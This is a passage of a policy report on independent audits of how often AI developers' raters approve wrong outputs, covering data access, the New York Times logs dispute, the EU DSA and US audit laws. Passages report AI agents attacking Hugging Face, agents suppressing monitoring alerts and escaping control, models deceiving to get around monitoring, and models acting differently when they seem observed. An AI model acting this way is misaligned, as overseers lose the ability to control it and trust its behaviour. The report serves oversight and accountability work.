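Sheahan and Carroll call for newer public collections that include long tasks and tools, and for developers to test them against private data. A developer can do this without releasing private conversations by publishing only how much the public estimates differed from its own.

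### Ways into private data

The simplest way to give researchers access is to publish the data. Anyone can then check anyone else's analysis, which is how Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found the missing stories in the QuALITY experiment. But nobody can withdraw data that others have copied, so publication suits prompts that raters wrote for the dataset better than questions from real users.

A secure facility keeps the data under the developer's or a third party's control. The non-profit OpenMined has built software for this, which Beers and Toner describe in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). It works roughly as follows:

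1. The company gives the researcher artificial data in the same format as the real data.
2. The researcher writes an analysis and tests it on the artificial data.
3. The company inspects the code to check that it won't reveal private information.
4. The company runs the approved code on the real data and returns only the results.

OpenMined has tried its software in two settings. Outside researchers used it to study the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and Dailymotion under the Christchurch Call, an initiative against extremist content online. Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used it to test a way of evaluating a model that hid the test questions from the developer and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from the evaluator. These pilots show that companies will accept such an arrangement, at least on a small scale, but neither involved preference data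 or users' conversations with a chatbot.

Researchers can run code remotely to test whether length or citations predict raters' choices. But expert re-grading requires a person to read the outputs, so the experts would have to work inside the facility, without taking text out. The facility would also need the tools that a good protocol requires, such as a way to run programs and look up sources.

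Another weakness is that the company can refuse code. It needs that power to protect users, but could also use it to block an embarrassing analysis. An outside reviewer could settle disputes, and a public log of refused requests would make abuse easier to spot.

### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

A court can order a company to give access against its will. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and sought ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced or drew on their articles. On 5 January 2026 a federal judge upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations. The judge, Sidney Stein, held that the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, had "adequately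 balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the 20 million logs as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded business and education customers and everyone who reached the models through the API. An auditor would welcome such a sample, since even 1% of it would be more than any expert could read. But the handover went badly, and most of the problems would also arise in an audit.

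The fullest account comes from one side, the News Plaintiffs (2026), who asked the court in July to penalise OpenAI for allegedly withholding and destroying evidence. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to the Associated Press article *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI replaced more than a million of the sampled conversations because it had since deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved web material. A sample is no longer random if some kinds of conversation are more likely to be lost before anyone collects them. According to the filing, OpenAI keeps logs in searchable form for 30 days before it deletes or compresses them, so an auditor should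 draw the sample within that period instead of going back two years.

Removing personal details caused a second dispute. OpenAI (2025) wrote to the court that de-identifying 20 million records was technically complicated and that handing them over early would greatly increase the risk to privacy. The logs it delivered in December contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, or roughly 950 per conversation. Wang said at a January hearing that the redactions had made the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version a week later. Redaction as heavy as in the first version would also make expert re-grading unreliable.

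The News Plaintiffs also say that OpenAI already had 78 million de-identified conversations, prepared for its own purposes. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). If the plaintiffs' account is accurate, the burden of de-identification is a weaker objection to an audit than OpenAI's statements in the case suggested, particularly if the audit covers only a few thousand outputs.

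Earlier in the case, the plaintiffs had inspected OpenAI's training data in a secure facility, a single room in San Francisco with laptops that OpenAI supplied. They reported nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week and complained that OpenAI refused to install some of their software. They also said that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* attributes the erasure to a change in a machine's settings that the plaintiffs had requested. It says the change wiped a temporary drive on which they should not have stored their work, and that they only needed to run the searches again. A facility for auditors would avoid some of these problems if a third party ran it and both sides agreed on the software and backups beforehand.

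Litigation is also an expensive way to get data. O'Brien and Noveck report that the Times has spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies, including one against Perplexity. That is almost ten times the $2.9 million estimated earlier for the experts in the larger audit.

Even when a court orders a company to hand over logs, only the parties get access, and only for their case. OpenAI says it provided the logs under controls that stop the plaintiffs from copying material not directly relevant to the case. The orders cover users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers, not raters' judgments of outputs in training, so the logs alone could not give a false-positive rate.

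OpenAI says that Anthropic agreed to produce five million of its users' conversations in another lawsuit, and that both Wang and the Times relied on this example.

### Re-identification and consent

Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. A chatbot conversation usually reveals more than a search, because people explain their circumstances in full sentences.

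*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) found personal information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code in WildChat, where users may not have noticed they were sharing it. It also found that software for detecting names and addresses misses sensitive subjects such as sexual preferences and drug use. The users had explicitly agreed to publication, but the other people in their emails and documents had not.

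Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person from published statistics. The facility adds random noise to each count, with a typical size of √2 ÷ ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. If each user contributes at most one conversation and ε is 1, the noise is about 1.4. In an audit with 1,470 wrong outputs per model, noise of that size in the two counts would change the false-positive rate by about a tenth of a percentage point. Privacy is therefore a poor reason to withhold the rate itself. But differential privacy doesn't protect users from the experts who read their conversations, so those experts need confidentiality agreements and a secure place to work.

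Raters need protection as well, because an employer who wants to punish slow work could identify someone from a rater code combined with working hours, language and qualifications. Researchers usually need only broad categories, such as "under two minutes" and "trained in medicine".

A developer could most easily get consent by asking users in advance whether independent researchers may read their conversations, separately from whether the company may train on them. People who agree may use the chatbot differently from people who refuse. To measure the difference, the developer could run the same automated grader over both groups' conversations and publish only the rate of flagged outputs for each group. If the grader flagged 2% of outputs for consenting users and 3% for other users, readers would know that the consenting users' conversations probably understate the problem.

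OpenAI objects that the order in the New York Times case exposes tens of millions of people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit, and users had no say in it. The objection is much weaker against a study of a few thousand conversations from users who have agreed to take part.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets approved researchers request private data from very large online services. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. ChatGPT had reported 159 million monthly users, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026), a report for The Next Web.

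The new duties have not yet begun and are due to start in January 2027. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, sets the deadline at four months after notification, "i.e. by January 2027". This matches the text of the law in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. The summary of Stanciuc's article gives the end of November 2026, but that is only three months after the designation, and the article's own introduction gives OpenAI four months.

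#### How researchers apply

Article 40 of the DSA, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, requires researchers to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge, so Surge AI, for example, could not apply. Applications about ChatGPT go to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, directly or through the regulator in the researchers' country.

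The regulator has 80 working days to send OpenAI a request or explain why it won't, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). It can extend this period, but researchers who apply in the first week of January 2027 can expect an answer around the end of April. Once OpenAI receives a request, it has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. OpenAI must propose an alternative when it does this, and the regulator decides within another 15 days.

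The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Commercial objections can lead to stricter conditions of access, but they are not automatic grounds for refusal. The regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment, and the company cannot restrict their analytical tools unless the request allows it. That would prevent a software dispute like the one in San Francisco.

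The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, take readers away from news sites. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives this as an example of what outsiders could do with ChatGPT.

The DSA also entitles researchers to data that are already public on a service. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give adequate access even to those data, after a similar preliminary finding against X in 2024. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) concludes that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder research under Article 40.

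#### Whether chat logs and preference data are in scope

The official texts do not settle this. A request must concern the designated service, and the data must be necessary to study a "systemic risk" in the EU or the measures against it.

The first difficulty is which service is covered, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine and many conversations involve no search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says it will have powers to investigate the designated services' functions and "any related system". Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, had argued for treating it as a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform. Vermeulen and Lemoine read the designation as covering the search function. They think there is a case that the chat function is a related system, but regard the question as open.

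The second difficulty is the list of systemic risks. It includes illegal content and harm to elections, public health, well-being, minors and fundamental rights, which include consumer protection, but not wrong answers in general. A study of false medical advice that users approve would fit the list well, but a study of faulty median functions probably would not, even though errors in code are among the easiest to verify.

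The Delegated Regulation gives examples of data that researchers can request. They include users' engagement histories, other interaction data and the results of A/B tests, but not chat logs or preference data. The list is open-ended, and the Regulation expects it to change. On a reasonable reading, the prospects are:

| Data | Case for access |
|---|---|
| Conversations with web search | Strongest, since search is the basis of the designation |
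| Conversations without web search | Depends on whether chat counts as a related system |
| Thumbs-up ratings and A/B tests | Good, because both resemble the Regulation's examples |
| Paid raters' preference data | Weakest, since researchers would have to show that a listed risk arises from how OpenAI trained the model |

Researchers could strengthen a request for preference data by tying it to a measure that OpenAI relies on. For example, if OpenAI told the Commission that it reduces harm to users' mental health by training on experts' ratings, researchers could argue that they need those ratings to assess whether the measure works.

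The Commission and the Irish regulator can also require a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithmic systems. They could use this power to ask about raters' error rates without waiting for researchers to apply, but they may use the data they obtain only to check compliance with the Act.

#### Independent audits

The DSA also requires OpenAI to assess its systemic risks and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors are entitled to access all relevant data and premises. They cannot audit OpenAI for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result, and they must not have sold it other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months.

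These auditors will have better access than any researcher, but their job is to decide whether OpenAI has complied with the law. Their opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". OpenAI could get a positive opinion even if nobody had measured how often raters approve wrong outputs, because the Act does not require it. An auditor could still ask how OpenAI knows that its graders catch false health advice, and recommend expert re-grading if the answer is unconvincing. OpenAI would then have a month to explain how it will follow the recommendation or justify not doing so.

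## Why developers resist or accept outside audits, and what the law requires

A leading developer could easily afford even the larger of the two audits priced earlier, so cost is a poor explanation for the lack of published figures on missed errors. Developers have other reasons to keep auditors out, some more valid than others.

### Error rates as evidence in court

A published error rate could help anyone who sues the developer. California's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates the legal risk, although it concerns hacking and safety promises, not the error rate of ChatGPT's answers. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, filed it on 16 November 2026. It centres on a July attack by about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models.

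Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cited two of OpenAI's disclosures. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California also says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public.

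The state is therefore using both what OpenAI published and what it did not. A developer that keeps its missed-error rate private may be no safer, because investigators can demand internal records, as Bonta's office did with a subpoena in September. The state also calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and a developer that has measured a problem cannot easily claim that the resulting harm surprised it. A cautious lawyer might conclude that never measuring the rate is safest, which would be worse for users than measuring it privately.

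California is seeking $2,500 for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company, as well as any profits from the alleged violations. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it found that each defendant had committed 100,000, the penalties would come to $500 million.

A developer that honestly publishes how often its model misleads evaluators, along with its method, gains some protection because it is hard to accuse a company of hiding what it has announced. Lawmakers can add more protection. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act, for instance, would ban knowingly misleading statements in the reports it requires but would exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. A patient who followed wrong medical advice could still quote the published rate in a lawsuit under another law. Developers' fear of lawsuits is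 therefore reasonable, and it most affects companies that publish voluntarily.

### Trade secrets

Preference data are expensive to collect, and a rival could train its own reward model on them. The instructions to raters also show in detail what a company wants from its model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive.

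In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimates how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold the data but a weak reason to withhold the rate. A competitor cannot train a better model by knowing that raters approve 64% of another model's errors. The figure might embarrass the company, but that does not make it a trade secret. Auditors can also inspect secret material without taking it away. The FRONTIER Act would require a company to show its auditor unredacted records, but would let the company make the auditor work on its premises and restrict copying and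 note-taking.

If outsiders see only a summary, the company also chooses the wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. A developer could similarly report a 69% rate of missed errors as "below 70%", so an audit should publish the number and its margin of error.

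### Looking worse than silent rivals

If one developer announces that 5% of its outputs are wrong but approved, while two competitors publish nothing, news reports will name the first company, and some customers will move to a competitor whose unpublished figure might be 8%. OpenAI has already made a similar complaint. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the California suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, Boone reports.

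False-positive rates that companies measure separately would not be comparable, because they depend on the raters as well as the model. If one company's raters approve 40% of wrong outputs and another's approve 70%, the second company's model may be more misleading, or its raters may have less time. An outside body could distinguish these explanations by having a single panel rate both models' outputs. If the panel approved 55% of the wrong outputs from each model, the companies' raters would account for the original difference.

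The same body could publish every company's results on the same day, so that no company has to go first. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already taken part in a common exercise, the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. According to its redaction statement, the report leaves out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. The companies' willingness to join the pilot is encouraging, but it does not show that they would join a study of missed errors, which would touch their products more directly.

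### Delay and leaks

Outside assessments can be slow. METR's study of research at Anthropic took more than eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A developer that had to wait that long before each release would fall behind competitors that did not.

An audit of production outputs need not delay a release, because the outputs exist only after the release. The grading can also go quickly. At 50 minutes each, the 2,100 outputs in the smaller audit would take 1,750 hours, or two and a half weeks for 20 experts each working 35 hours a week. Agreeing on access and removing personal data would probably take longer than the grading.

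Auditors can also lose secrets. METR (2026) reports two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, and it has since spent more on security.

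Developers have reason to worry about an organisation that holds several developers' secrets. But an auditor who re-grades outputs doesn't need model weights or training code, and can leave the conversations in a secure facility. The auditor would take away little more than verdicts and counts.

### Why a developer might agree

Customers have reason to doubt a company's own figures. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, compares AI audits to financial ones. Accounting firms stake their reputations on the accounts they approve, and Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. A hospital or law firm choosing a model would learn more from an audited missed-error rate than from a benchmark score, because it will bear the consequences of errors its staff don't notice. So far, though,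 there is little evidence that customers choose models because they have been audited.

A law that binds every large developer also means that none has to accept audits before its competitors do. At a meeting with lawmakers in September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI had backed state laws on AI before, but never a federal requirement for outside assessment.

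The bill would also replace varied state rules with a single standard. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, presents this as one of its main benefits, and companies may want it at least as much as the audits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a leaked draft bill written by Anthropic as stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure the draft was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

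OpenAI supports the audits in the bill, but they deal with catastrophic risk, and a company can endorse them without showing anyone how often its raters miss errors. OpenAI has not offered to let outsiders re-grade a random sample of ChatGPT's answers, to publish how often its raters approve wrong ones, or to open its preference data to researchers.

The most practical reason for developers to accept an audit is early warning, because outsiders notice things a company's own staff overlook. When METR (2026) reviewed a risk report Anthropic wrote in February, it found that the company had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

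In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt that the new GPT-4o was slightly off, but users liked it. If experts had re-graded a few hundred of the answers that users preferred, OpenAI might have had firmer grounds than its testers' impressions for delaying the release.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument, made in its August Risk Report, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims nobody intended) was low as of mid-July. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of that report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments.

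The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

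METR has since gained much deeper access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and the use of internal tools, though it can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Deeper access can bring heavier redaction. METR's November study drew on extensive internal data and lost most of its best evidence to redaction, whereas the October review used only one document and had nothing redacted.

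METR could still publish its main conclusions, including unwelcome ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

These reviews do not cover ordinary wrong answers, because Anthropic's Risk Report deals only with catastrophes. An audit of missed errors should lose less to redaction, since its main result is a number. Readers can interpret that number only if the auditor also publishes the definition of "wrong", the sampling method and the share of conversations excluded. Publishing these details would not help a rival train a model.

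### What the rules require

Most existing rules tell developers to assess their own risks and publish the results. That is the approach in California, New York and parts of the EU's AI Act, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an analysis by a law firm. Newer American rules add outside checks or prepare for them:

| Rule | Who is covered | Outside audit | Status |
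|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million | Every year, from January 2028 | Law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Not required | Law |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | Study of how to license auditors | Law |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for larger ones | Every year, plus continuing assessment of the largest | Bill |
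| White House accord | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Voluntary |

"Frontier models" here are the most powerful general-purpose models, which the FRONTIER Act defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

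#### Illinois

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, update it every year and undergo an annual independent audit. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives the revenue threshold for large developers.

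The Act sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, but exempts some of the information from public-records requests. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A user who received a wrong answer cannot sue under it.

Nothing in the summary requires a developer to measure missed errors. The Act addresses catastrophic risk, and an auditor could probably complete an audit without reading any ordinary conversations.

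#### California and Virginia

California already requires large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, under a 2025 law known as SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that the state now needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Two new laws deal with auditors. According to Transparency Coalition, SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public registry and bans anyone who is not on it from conducting AI audits.

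As described, neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, show one anything or publish a result. But if the working groups' standards included expert re-grading, every registered auditor would have a recognised method for measuring missed errors when a customer or another law required the figure. Under AB 1405, academics might also have to register before re-grading a chatbot's answers, if the state counts that as an audit.

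Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent auditors and to recommend a law. The legislature could consider a bill in early 2027. Until then, the law gives auditors no access and requires no publication.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced the bill with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and the House sent it to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

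The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two kinds of outside check. The first is an annual audit for "large" developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own published safety plan and must have access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets but must describe and justify each redaction.

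The second kind of check applies to "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending. They must retain a government-licensed organisation to judge whether their safety measures are good enough, which is a harder test than whether they followed their own plan. The organisation must report to the Commerce Department and the developer at least every six months and describe any limits on what it could see. Both kinds of check carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues.

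The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack. Its closest provision to misleading outputs requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The requirement would not cover a chatbot that falsely tells a user it has run some tests.

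A determined auditor could still use the second check to measure some missed errors, because that check covers the company's "risk-monitoring". Suppose a developer relies on engineers to approve the code that AI agents write for its security systems. The auditor could have experts re-grade a sample of the approved code and calculate how often the engineers let dangerous faults through. This would give an evaluator false-positive rate for one important task, but not for the answers the public receives.

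The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties for catastrophic risk. The summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill targets, so the state's first audits in 2028 might never take place. The federal audits would begin a year after the bill became law.

#### The White House accord

Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, but it had no deadlines until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and minimum internal standards for those controls are due by the end of January 2027.

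The commitments do not specify what the auditor may see, what anyone must publish or when the audit must finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. It could also ask the auditor to measure missed errors, which the commitments neither forbid nor encourage. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed.

#### The EU code of practice

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. That law is separate from the Digital Services Act, which covers ChatGPT as a search engine. The code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

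Signatories must give independent evaluators adequate access to these models, unless a model is as safe as one that has already passed or the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signatories send a detailed report to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public receives at most a summary.

The risks that every signatory must assess include harmful manipulation, which the code defines as the large-scale or targeted distortion of people's beliefs and behaviour. That definition would not cover an assistant that learned to write persuasive but faulty programs, and the code does not require anyone to compare raters' verdicts with experts'.

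### Independence and competence

Critics doubt that today's auditors are independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre alongside some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

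METR takes no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models for its work, as Bot Mutiny notes. In its reviews, METR has twice found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. That counts in its favour, though a more distant reviewer might have been harsher.

The problem extends beyond METR because people move between AI companies and their critics. The Carnegie report discloses that one of its contributors has since joined Anthropic and another has joined OpenAI. Few people understand these systems well, and the developers want to hire those who do.

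Embedding auditors in a company's offices could weaken their independence further. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, fears that auditors will befriend the staff. But he also thinks auditors need access to people more than access to documents, and it is hard to give them that access without risking such friendships.

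An audit of missed errors largely avoids this dilemma. The experts judge outputs without knowing which model wrote them and never need to meet the developer's staff. The auditor who draws the sample does deal with the company, so independence matters most at that step.

Auditors may also lack the necessary expertise. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Re-grading production outputs requires other experts, such as doctors, lawyers and programmers, whom an organisation of AI researchers may not employ. The FRONTIER Act would allow auditors to subcontract specialised work, which is probably the practical solution.

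Models may also behave differently with users who seem to be experts. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, that varied only the user's apparent identity. The differences were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Chiodo therefore wants auditors to sample a model's behavior in situations that don't look like tests. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples cannot reveal new problems before they happen. He is right, but auditors have no better way to measure how often a known problem occurs than a random sample of answers to real users.

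AVERI, a non-profit that former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, wants audit reports to state how much confidence they deserve. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, outsiders test a model with limited access, much as they do today. At the fourth, the evidence would be strong enough for rival governments to rely on in a treaty. METR's October review, based on one document from the company, would rank near the bottom of this scale. An auditor who draws the sample and tests the developer's usual raters would need more access than the first level provides, but far less than the fourth.

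A scale of this kind grades an audit's depth but not its choice of subject, which is the main concern of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington. The group sees real benefits in outside assessment, such as fewer conflicts of interest, but its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that designing tests that measure what assessors want them to is still very hard. Expert re-grading has an advantage here because in each verdict the expert names a specific error that someone else can check.

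The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) argues that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do. The American audit rules for frontier models could fail similarly. A developer could pass every audit the rules require even if its raters approved most of the wrong answers they saw, and could then advertise the model as independently audited.
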